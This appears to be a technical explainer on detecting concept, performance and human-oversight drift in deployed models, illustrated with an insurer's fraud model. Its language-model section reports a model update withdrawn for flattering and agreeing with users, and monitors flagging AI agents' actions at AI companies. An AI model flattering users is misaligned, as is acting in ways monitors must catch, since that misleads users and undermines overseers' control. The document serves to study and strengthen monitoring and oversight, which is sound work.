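| Concept drift also changes how many cases fall near the model's decision boundary | Count the claims on which the model is nearly undecided | When fraudsters imitate claims that the model confidently clears |
| The first labels to arrive are typical of the rest | Estimate final outcomes from early ones | When simple cases close first |

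*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes counting nearly undecided cases as a way to track P(Y|X) "vicariously". This can work when a new kind of fraud produces claims unlike those the model learned from. But fraudsters have a reason to imitate the claims the insurer pays without hesitation, so their claims may not differ in this way.

### Solozobov's experiment

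In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), Solozobov tested label-free proxies on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He divided the 182 days of data into six 30-day windows and trained a simple fraud model on the first. He monitored the model's scores, its uncertainty and the distributions of 52 input features on the other five. He injected three kinds of drift, each growing stronger from window to window, and counted drift as detected in a window if the proxies lowered a summary score by more than 0.05 compared with the undisturbed data.

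| Injected change | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| Data drift: random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift: noise in the features, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift: fraudulent transactions relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the concept drift scenario, relabelling cut the fraud rate to 0.2% by the last window, and every proxy reading was the same as on the undisturbed data. The relabelling changes P(Y) as well as P(Y|X), so this is not quite pure concept drift, but this does not affect detectors that use only features.

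The zero follows from the design, since the same features passed through the same model must give the same readings. Solozobov also found a change of exactly zero in a companion study of 1.37 million consumer loans, and describes it as a structural verification. The proxies detected every case of the other two kinds, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would detect a subtle change, because the feature PSI reached 12.9 to 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm level of 0.25.

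The summary score, which Solozobov calls evidence sufficiency, rates from 0 to 1 how well the available evidence supports continued reliance on a system:

S = A × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness).

Completeness is the share of decisions with confirmed labels. Freshness shrinks by about 2% a day as the latest labels age. Reliability is the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its fraud alerts that are correct with the share of frauds it finds. Representativeness falls as the inputs move away from the reference period. The multiplier A equals 1 when completeness is at least 0.6 and reliability is at least 0.15, and shrinks in proportion when either is lower. Fresh labels therefore cannot make up for an unreliable model. A score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient and one below 0.5 as insufficient. In the last window of the concept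 drift scenario, the score calculated from the true labels was 0.008, while the score estimated from the proxies was 0.294.

Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, during which no new labels arrived. At day 60 the score was 0.418 without drift, 0.346 with data drift, 0.290 with mixed drift and 0.242 with concept drift. Concept drift lowered the score most because reliability enters the formula twice, once in the sum and once through A. These figures come from decay functions built into the simulator, so they show how the formula behaves, not how fast evidence ages in practice.

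The score needs to be calibrated for each deployment. In the experiment, the simple model's F1 score was 0.133, so even with complete, fresh labels and no drift, the sum in brackets is only 0.74 and the evidence could never count as sufficient. Solozobov had lowered the reliability threshold from a default of 0.7 to suit this model. With the default, the same evidence would score 0.14 instead of 0.66. He did not test which action an owner should take at a given score.

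### Auditing a random sample

Reliable detection therefore needs labels, but few sources describe how to use them to detect concept drift. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor it, fewer than for any other property in the review. One is the paper by Pham and colleagues, and the other, by Zenisek and colleagues, is about predicting machine failures. Many more sources track predictive performance, which would reveal harmful concept drift once labels arrive, but a drop in performance can also have other causes.

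The simplest method is to audit a random sample. Every month the insurer draws claims at random, including claims it has already paid, and an experienced adjuster determines whether each was fraudulent. The insurer then groups similar claims and compares each group's results with those from an audit in the reference period. Without the grouping, a change in the mix of claims could be mistaken for concept drift. If 4% of motor claims and 10% of water damage claims are fraudulent, a wet winter that raises the share of water damage claims from 20% to 40% raises the overall fraud rate from 5.2% to 6.4%, though the rate within each group is the same. Zhu and Zhao (2026) warn in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* that standard tests on inputs and outcomes together can raise an alarm when only the mix of inputs has changed.

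Suppose that the insurer audits 1,000 motor claims in each period and finds that fraud has risen from 4% to 7%. The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fraud rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of audited claims, and p the rate in both samples combined, here 5.5%. This gives 0.03 / 0.0102, or about 2.9. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about 0.3% of the time, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the relationship has changed. The result would survive a Bonferroni correction for ten groups, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.81.

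Audits of this size are expensive, but with only 100 claims per period, the same rates would give a z of 0.9, which could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7% in one group, the insurer needs about 900 audited claims per period. It also has to keep the auditors' standards constant, because stricter auditors would produce the same rise. It could perhaps do this by mixing some old claims into the new batch.

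Grouping relies on an assumption too. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that when the inputs are continuous, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5% under all circumstances detects any given drift at most 5% of the time, even with labels. This is because no two claims are exactly alike, so if the fraud rate could jump arbitrarily between almost identical claims, any difference between the samples might come from the particular claims in them. A test can do better if the insurer assumes, for example, that similar claims carry similar risks. This assumption is less likely to hold across a group that is too broad, because the mix of claims can shift within it.

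The insurer can also reweight the recent claims, instead of grouping them, so that their mix matches the reference period, and run an ordinary two-sample test such as MMD on inputs and outcomes together. In the wet winter, each water damage claim would count as 0.2/0.4, or half a claim, and each motor claim as 0.8/0.6, or one and a third. With many features, the insurer has to estimate these weights, and Lee and colleagues stress that the test depends on their accuracy. *WATCH* (2025) applies reweighting to continuous monitoring. An alarm from this method means either that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights no longer describe the change in the inputs, and someone has to find out which.

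Another approach tests whether the period helps predict the outcome once the inputs are known. For each claim, the insurer multiplies two differences: the actual outcome minus the outcome predicted from the inputs, and the period (1 for recent, 0 for reference) minus the predicted chance that the claim is recent. If P(Y|X) is the same in both periods, these products average zero for every kind of claim. For the audited motor claims, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.0075. Zhu and Zhao extend this to outcomes with many dimensions, using a technique from generative modelling.

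### Refitting a model on recent labels

Another way to detect a change is to train a new model on recent labels and compare its predictions with the deployed model's on the same cases. If the deployed model predicts an average fraud risk of 4% for 1,000 motor claims and the new one predicts 7%, the mix of claims cannot explain the gap. The insurer can also look up the claims on which the predictions differ most.

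Pham and colleagues built a detector of this kind, CDSeer, for the telecommunications company Ericsson. It sorts recent cases into clusters and selects a few from each for experts to label, at most about 1% of the data. It then spreads those labels to neighbouring cases and trains an "inspector" model on the result. The inspector and the deployed model both classify each new case, and CDSeer raises an alarm when their classifications differ too often. On Ericsson's data, CDSeer's precision (the share of alarms that were real) was 57.1% higher than an earlier method's, with 99% fewer labels.

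Two models can disagree without any drift, because models trained on different samples always differ a little and the new model may be better at a kind of claim that was rare when the old one was trained. To measure the effect of sampling, the insurer can shuffle the old and new labelled claims together, as it does for MMD, split them in half, and record how much models trained on the two halves disagree. Only disagreement well above that level suggests drift.

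Comparing models can also find drift that leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes the link between a model's losses and real drift as "rather vague". Suppose the insurer already investigates every claim without a receipt. If the share of these claims that warrant investigation rises from 60% to 72%, the error rate on them falls from 40% to 28%. A detector that raises an alarm only when errors increase, such as the Drift Detection Method, would miss the change.

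### Requesting labels selectively

The insurer can use fewer labels by requesting them only when it suspects drift. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes a two-layer test. The first layer runs continuously without true labels. When it signals possible drift, the system requests true labels to check whether the drift is real. This reduces the false alarms typical of label-free detectors. If the first layer uses only inputs, however, pure concept drift will not trigger it, and the system will not request the labels.

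Pyeon and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling a fixed number of cases in every period. Their method is for models that predict a number, such as the cost of a repair. Some of the labels go to cases similar to those with large past errors, in proportion to the square of the error, so cases like a claim the model misjudged by £3,000 get nine times as many labels as cases like one it misjudged by £1,000. The rest go to regions of the input space that nobody has checked for a long time. The method tracks a running average of the largest errors, because an average over all cases could hide a local drift. In simulations and a case study of UK electricity prices, it detected local drift with fewer labels than the alternatives.

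Labels chosen this way overrepresent difficult claims, so their raw error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate across the portfolio. The insurer can correct for this by recording each claim's probability of selection and weighting the results by its inverse, so that a claim with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten claims. Claims with no chance of selection remain unmonitored, so part of the budget should always go to a random sample.

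## Performance drift: detecting worse results

Once labels arrive, the insurer can check for performance drift directly by calculating the same performance measure for recent claims as it did at approval and comparing the two values. The result depends on which measure it chooses, how many claims it labels and whether it checks groups separately.

### Choosing the metric

The error rate treats all mistakes alike and mostly reflects performance on the more common class. If 4% of motor claims are fraudulent, a model that approves every claim is right 96% of the time but finds no fraud. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to track other metrics too. Two common ones are recall, the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags for investigation, and precision, the share of flagged claims that are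 fraudulent. An insurer that loses more from a missed fraud than from a needless investigation should care most about recall.

Some metrics also move when only the mix of cases changes. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) separates metrics that depend on how common the positive class is, such as accuracy and precision, from those that don't, such as recall. Suppose the model flags 80% of the claims that deserve investigation and 5% of the others. If 20% of claims deserve investigation, its precision is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. If that share falls to 10%, precision drops to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, although the model treats each class as before. The drop matters because investigators now waste more of their time, but recall would stay at 80% and not show it.

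If the insurer uses the model's probabilities, for instance to set aside money for future payments, it should also track calibration. The usual measure groups predictions into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps between predicted probability and actual frequency, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If 45% of the claims with a predicted fraud risk of 30% turn out to be fraudulent, that bin's gap is 15 points. The error rate might not change, because a claim with a 45% risk is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

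### How many labelled cases a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the error rate at approval and p₂ the higher rate that the insurer wants to be able to detect. Each window then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled cases. The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. For a rise from 10% to 13%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770. Smaller rises need far more labels:

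| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled cases per window |
|---|---|
| 11% | 14,700 |
| 13% | 1,770 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 20% | 200 |

These numbers largely determine how long the window must be. If auditors label 500 random claims a month, the insurer needs three and a half months to collect 1,770. A one-month window of 500 responds sooner but can reliably detect only a rise to about 16%. The insurer could run both, using the short window for sudden failures and the long one for gradual decline. As with the inputs, it should compare recent results with those at approval, not with the previous month's. It should also group claims by decision date and wait until nearly all the labels for each period are in before making the comparison.

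### Declines that an average hides

At approval, the model erred on 5% of motor claims, which made up 80% of all claims, and on 30% of water damage claims, which made up the other 20%, for an overall error rate of 10%. Suppose that the mix of claims stays the same, but the error rate rises to 38% on water damage and falls to 3% on motor. The overall rate is still 10% (2.4% + 7.6%), but customers with water damage get worse decisions.

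A decline in a small group barely changes the average, even if no other group improves. If 5% of customers write their claims in Polish and the error rate on those claims rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. The insurer would need 14,700 labelled claims per window to detect the overall rise, but only about 60 labelled Polish claims per window to detect the rise within that group.

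Checking every group for small declines requires many labelled claims, however. With ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 3,000 labelled claims per group in each window. The insurer might therefore test small groups only for large declines, and label more of their claims than a random sample would include. It should choose the groups before looking at the results, because if it searches enough groups, one will seem to have got worse by chance. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, relatively few sources looked for problems in subgroups.

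### Control charts and the Drift Detection Method

Factories faced the same statistical problem long before machine learning. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) traces modern error monitors to the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Such a chart plots the share of faulty items in each sample and raises an alarm when that share is more than three standard deviations above its normal level. For 500 audited claims and a normal error rate of 10%, the limit is 14.0%. False alarms are rare, but if the true rate has risen to 13%, the chart has only about a 25% chance of detecting the increase in any given month. The limit also assumes that inspectors apply the same standard throughout and that errors are independent, which is not the case when one storm produces 200 similar claims.

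The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, applies the idea to labels that arrive one at a time.

1. After the i-th labelled case, compute the running error rate p, which is the number of errors so far divided by i, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min. They represent the model's best level so far.
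3. If p + s rises to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving the new cases.
4. If p + s rises to p_min + 3s_min, raise an alarm, train a new model on the saved cases and start again from zero.

Suppose the insurer has labelled 1,000 claims with an error rate of 10%, its best level. Then s_min is 0.95 points, the warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is 12.8%. If the true error rate jumps to 15%, the running rate will typically trigger the alarm after about 700 more claims. If it rises only to 13%, the alarm takes about 3,750 claims, because the 1,000 older ones keep the running rate down. With 100,000 older claims at 10%, the same rise to 13% would take about 7,000 claims to trigger the alarm. DDM can also raise false alarms, because it tests after every label and its "best level" may be partly luck.

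DDM is called a concept drift detector because it was designed for models that learn from a continuous stream of labelled cases, where a rising error rate was the sign that the process behind the cases had changed. But the method uses only a record of right and wrong answers, so it responds to any cause of error. A wet winter, a new fraud scheme, a broken data feed and a stricter auditor could all produce the same alarm. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that if the model is fixed and deterministic and the rest of the system works properly, a lasting change in performance must come from the data. Even then, the cause may be data drift rather than concept drift.

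### Adaptive windows

DDM is slow after a long good record because it never forgets old results until it raises an alarm. ADWIN, a method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts its window instead. It keeps a list of recent results and considers the possible ways of cutting the list into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

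ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it discards the oldest results until no such gap remains. Here n is the total number of cases and δ the accepted risk of a false alarm. As long as nothing changes, the window grows and the estimate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent cases.

The drawback is a wide margin. With 5,000 cases in each part and δ at 5%, the gap has to exceed 5.2 points, though a version that accounts for the variance of the errors needs a smaller gap. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, with more than 2,700 experimental configurations, in which no detector was best for every type and speed of drift.

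### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test compares two bounds on the error rate. The first is an upper bound on the error rate at approval, which is estimated from a sample. In their simulation, with 1,000 approval cases, this bound was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. The second is a lower bound on the current error rate, taken from a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the owner checks. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

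With the same margin, an approval error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 3 points, the insurer would get an alarm only once it was confident that the current rate exceeded 15.5%. The test is deliberately strict, so a rise to 13% would almost never trigger an alarm. When Podkopaev and Ramdas applied the test to images of handwritten digits, with an increase of 10 points as the threshold for harm, the only distortion that consistently raised an alarm was moving the digits within the frame, which to a person is arguably the mildest of those they tried.

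If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a late drop in performance can take a long time to detect, as with DDM. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, which then sets a minimum average time until a false alarm instead of limiting the chance that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

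*WATCH* builds on conformal test martingales, which work like a gambler betting that something has changed. For each newly labelled case, the monitor measures the prediction error and calculates p, the share of reference cases (counting the new one) with an error at least as large, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with £1 and, if betting on large errors, multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each case. A large error with p = 0.1 turns £1 into £1.40, and a small one with p = 0.9 turns it into £0.60. Without drift the game is fair and, by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c is at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm at £100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If every new error fell in the worse half of the reference errors, the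 gambler would typically pass £100 after about 21 cases.

A standard martingale can raise an alarm after any change in the data, including a harmless one. In an experiment on medical spending data, it raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. The reweighting in *WATCH* avoids such alarms. The method also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, concept drift is the more likely cause.

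On three datasets with simulated concept drift, *WATCH* raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, set to zero tolerance and the same 1% false alarm rate, needed 537 to 803. The guarantee behind *WATCH* holds only if the distribution of each new case does not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition that the first four versions of the paper left out.

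### Estimating performance without labels

All these methods need labels. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) does without them by using the model's own probabilities. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, set out the method. If the probabilities are calibrated, 1,000 claims with an average probability of 70% should include about 700 that deserve investigation. Suppose that the model investigates those 1,000 claims and pays another 9,000 with an average probability of 2%. The expected results are:

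| Model's recommendation | Deserves investigation | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate (1,000 claims) | 700 | 300 |
| Pay (9,000 claims) | 180 | 8,820 |

The estimates are 70% for precision, about 80% (700/880) for recall, and 4.8% for the error rate. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive the full probability distribution of each metric, which gives the insurer a confidence interval. They prove that the estimated shares of correct and incorrect recommendations are right on average if calibration is perfect.

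The method can miss a drop in performance caused by concept drift, because its estimate is reliable only while the probabilities are calibrated, and concept drift breaks calibration. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate the claims that the model pays, so that 5% of the paid claims now deserve investigation instead of 2%. The model misses 450 such claims, its recall falls to 61% and its error rate rises to 7.5%. But the claims look as they did before, so the probabilities stay the same and CBPE still reports a recall of 80% and an error rate of 4.8%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses CBPE, warns that the method may understate changes in performance under concept drift, because it captures only the effect of a changed population.

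Data drift can harm calibration too. Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom work for the monitoring company NannyML, tested CBPE on samples of 500 cases from eight public datasets, each with a set of ordinary test cases and a set from a different population. On the ordinary cases, the average error of the accuracy estimate was at most 0.4 points on every dataset. On the shifted cases, it was below 4 points on six of the eight. The worst result came from ASSISTments, which records pupils' answers in an online tutoring system. The model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, and CBPE's estimate was off by 31.6 points. The estimate must have been about 90%, because an average confidence in the predicted class cannot fall below 50%. An owner relying on CBPE would therefore have seen a drop of about 4 points instead of about 36.

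Flühmann and colleagues found similar failures with chest X-rays. They trained a model on images in which two white bars usually accompanied the disease, then tested it on images where the bars were misleading. Estimates from CBPE and the other methods fell as the model's performance fell, but they were still too high. When the researchers varied the share of patients with the disease between 5% and 95%, none of the methods estimated performance reliably. This matters to the insurer because a rise in doubtful claims is the same kind of shift.

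Several newer methods try to repair calibration. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) describes one that recalibrates the model to the current inputs, which can help with data drift. Li and colleagues calibrate each class separately, because a correction fitted to all cases together can look accurate overall while leaving the model too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Their tool reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world image classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in how the images were taken, such as different scanners, so the result doesn't extend to concept drift.

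None of these corrections removes the need for new labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) shows that the error of its label-free estimate may grow in proportion to time, and proposes requesting true labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain. The insurer can best use CBPE as a provisional figure between audits. If an audit shows a recall of 61% where CBPE estimated 80%, the insurer should stop using the estimate until it has recalibrated the model.

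### Language models and agents

Many questions to a language model have more than one acceptable answer, so there may be no label to wait for. Owners often run a fixed test suite on a schedule instead. Because the questions stay the same, the owner can compare the results one by one, which reveals smaller changes than comparing two separate samples. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly in May and 880 in June. As separate samples, these results differ by an amount that chance could easily produce (z = 1.4). But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed, gives

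z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2,

and chance is an unlikely explanation. The insurer should run the suite several times on the same day first, to find out how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

A fixed test suite detects changes in the system but not changes in the world. If customers begin asking about a new product, the suite won't include it, and if the return policy changes, the stored answers become wrong. A suite can also be too narrow to support the conclusion its owner draws. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered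 "not prime", so the test showed that the model's usual answer had changed, but could not show that it had lost an ability.

Marking 1,000 answers by hand takes time, so many owners have another language model grade them. A change in the grader can then look like a change in the system, or hide one. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are good, and the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The assistant scores 87.5%. If an update makes the grader pass 40% of bad answers, the share of good answers could fall to about 86% with no change in the score. The insurer can guard against this by keeping the grader's version fixed where the provider allows it, and by having it regrade a set of answers that people have already marked to check whether the grader has changed.

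Checking only an agent's final answer can miss errors made along the way. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) divide failures among accepted answers into visible ones and hidden ones, where the answer looks acceptable but the agent retrieved the wrong document or relied on a faulty tool result. If 2% of runs end in a visibly wrong answer and another 5% contain only a hidden failure, checking final answers gives a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%. Opoku and Banahene score each step and combine the scores into one for the whole run. In their experiments, many of them synthetic, this kept the risk among accepted runs below the target, while final-answer checks alone could miss retrieval and tool failures.

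### Changes on the provider's side

Customers of a language model provider cannot assume that the model will stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for this behavior.

Results can also decline when the provider hasn't deliberately changed the model. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure faults that had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the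 problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Customers would have had trouble detecting the first fault early on. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a nightly suite of 200 questions would have only one or two misrouted, and a bad answer to one of them would look like ordinary variation. A suite is much better at detecting a change that affects every request. To detect intermittent faults, the insurer also needs to sample live traffic, and to record the time and model version of each answer so that it can later match complaints to incidents.

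### How common decline is

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), by Daniel Vela and colleagues, who trained four types of model on each of 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They observed degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. The common paraphrase, "91% of machine learning models degrade", overstates this result. The figure doesn't measure how much the models got worse. The four models trained on each dataset are affected by the same changes, so the 128 results are not independent. The models in the study were also never updated, whereas many owners retrain theirs regularly.

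In Kivimäki and colleagues' 2025 experiment, accuracy was lower on the shifted cases in all eight datasets, by 1 to 8 points in seven and by 36 in ASSISTments. The datasets come from a benchmark designed to test models under shift, so these drops are probably larger than a typical owner would see. Neither study is a survey of deployed systems, and the share of deployed systems that decline remains unknown.

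### How well anyone has tested the monitors

There is little evidence that monitors detect such declines in practice. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation for 45 of 78 monitoring approaches or tools. Of those 45, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from vendors' websites. One vendor, for example, claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, but that isn't evidence that the product detects declines. Of the other 33 approaches or tools, 22 had tests on stored datasets, two had user studies and nine had evaluations in live production. The evaluations focused on technical measures such as detection accuracy and speed, and few examined whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results.

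The insurer can test its monitor on old data. It takes a year of labelled claims, picks a date, and changes enough correct results from that date onward into errors to raise the error rate from 10% to 13%. It then replays the year through the monitor. Repeating this several hundred times with different random changes shows how often the monitor detects the decline and after how many claims. Replaying shuffled versions of the year with no added errors shows how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

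## Control drift: measuring human oversight

The insurer approved its model on the assumption that reviewers would check every recommendation and catch 80% of the errors. To notice control drift, the insurer needs to record these assumptions and measure whether they still hold.

### What an approved design assumes about people

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for recording how people oversee an AI system, and applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template covers who oversees the system, their skills and authority, the information they receive, how often they check, and how they decide to intervene. In the hiring example, completing the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

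The insurer's record might read as follows. Eight adjusters review all 10,000 recommendations a month, each within two working days. A motor claim takes 5 minutes to review and a water damage claim takes 10. The adjusters see the full claim file and can change the route, and no payment goes out until one of them approves it. A manager from another department re-examines a sample of decisions every week.

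Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Reviewers with plenty of time can't spot a forged invoice that their screen doesn't display, and spotting it doesn't help if the payment has already gone out. Srivastava treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action.

The assumption about time is the easiest to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for substantive review as

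V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L the time that one review takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. With 80% motor claims, the average review takes 6 minutes, so 10,000 claims take 1,000 hours, exactly what eight adjusters with 125 hours each can supply. In the wet winter, when water damage doubles to 40% of claims, the average rises to 7 minutes and the total to 1,167 hours. Claims then pile up, or reviewers hurry, or they skip some. Data drift can therefore cause control drift even if every reviewer is as conscientious as before.

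### Measures from the review records

| Measure | Definition | Value at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | Cases that a person reviewed / cases that the design requires a person to review | 100% |
| Interval between reviews | Time from one periodic check to the next | 7 days |
| Relative review time | Actual time / expected time for a case of that difficulty | 1.0 |
| Backlog | Cases waiting / cases that the team can review in a day | At most 2 days |
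| Intervention rate | Outputs that people override, stop or correct / all outputs | 9.8% |
| Correctness of interventions | Justified interventions / all interventions | 82% (800 of 980) |
| Time from alarm to action | Time from an alarm until someone has stopped or corrected the problem | 1 hour |
| Autonomy measure | 1 − (decisions made without meaningful human review / all decisions) | 1.0 |

The share of cases that people review means little unless it is compared with the share the system was designed to have reviewed, because systems need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

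The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on which cases go unreviewed. Suppose the insurer's reviewers skip half of the 2,000 water damage claims. They still review 90% of all claims, but the skipped ones contain 300 of the model's 1,000 errors. Even if reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they check, their overall catch rate falls to 56%.

For periodic checks, the longest gap is more informative than the average gap. A manager who does all four of a month's spot checks in the last week averages one a week but leaves decisions unchecked for three weeks. Srivastava proposes default intervals for human review, from weekly for the most consequential risks to yearly for the least, but notes that they are illustrative and not derived from data.

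Review time needs to be adjusted for difficulty. If reviewers still average 6 minutes per claim in the wet winter, when claims need 7, the relative review time has fallen to 0.86 even though the average is unchanged. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that such cuts matter. After a promotion reduces the hours allotted to each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

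If the adjusters instead take the full 7 minutes, they finish about 8,570 claims a month and the backlog grows by 1,430. A short backlog is reassuring only if the relative review time has not fallen, since reviewers can keep the backlog short by hurrying. Backlogs can also grow suddenly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) considers an incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 actions by AI agents at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear, though the company could presumably review faster in an emergency.

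Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to a problem into the time until a monitor flags it, the time until a person starts reviewing the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after the review began. A log that measures response time from the flag to the start of review would show 3 minutes.

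*The Social Responsibility Stack* measures autonomy as the share of decisions that are not "automation-only". A decision is automation-only if it lacks meaningful human review, an opportunity to override or a way to contest it. In the paper's hospital triage example, the measure must stay at 0.8 or above. The insurer has to define "meaningful" in a way that its records can confirm. It might require that the reviewer opened the claim documents and spent at least half the expected time. If 3,000 of 10,000 claims fail this test, the measure is 0.7. A laxer rule would give a higher value, so the insurer should use the same rule every month. The paper also uses the same name and symbol for a different formula, which counts forced and irreversible actions by users, so anyone reporting a value should include the formula.

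All these measures depend on complete logs. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* recommends testing the logs by having a team rebuild one recent case from its records: what the system received and produced, who reviewed it, what changed afterwards and which version was running. It suggests 72 hours as a starting time limit for this in some workflows. If the team can't establish who reviewed a claim, the insurer shouldn't trust a coverage figure computed from the same records.

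### Why the intervention rate is ambiguous

The intervention rate is easy to compute and needs no labels, but it mixes the performance of the model with that of the reviewers. Let e be the model's error rate, c the catch rate, and f the false-override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly override. Reviewers intervene on errors in e × c of all cases and on correct recommendations in (1 − e) × f of them, so

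intervention rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

At approval this was 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.08 + 0.018, or 9.8%. Suppose that a year later it has fallen to 5.12%. At least two histories fit:

| | At approval | The model improved | The reviewers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| False-override rate | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Intervention rate | 9.8% | 5.12% | 5.12% |
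| Uncorrected model errors, as a share of all decisions | 2% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| All wrong decisions after review | 3.8% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Justified share of interventions | 82% | 63% | 68% |

If the model improved, customers get better decisions than at approval, but if the reviewers got worse, more than twice as many decisions are wrong. An insurer that checks only the overrides to find out which happened could reach the wrong conclusion. As the last row shows, a smaller share of overrides is justified when the model has improved than when the reviewers have got worse, because a better model leaves fewer errors to find while reviewers keep making needless changes at the same rate.

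An unchanged intervention rate doesn't prove stability either. If the model's error rate doubles to 20% and the catch rate falls to 41%, the intervention rate is still 9.8%, but 11.8% of all decisions are now uncorrected model errors.

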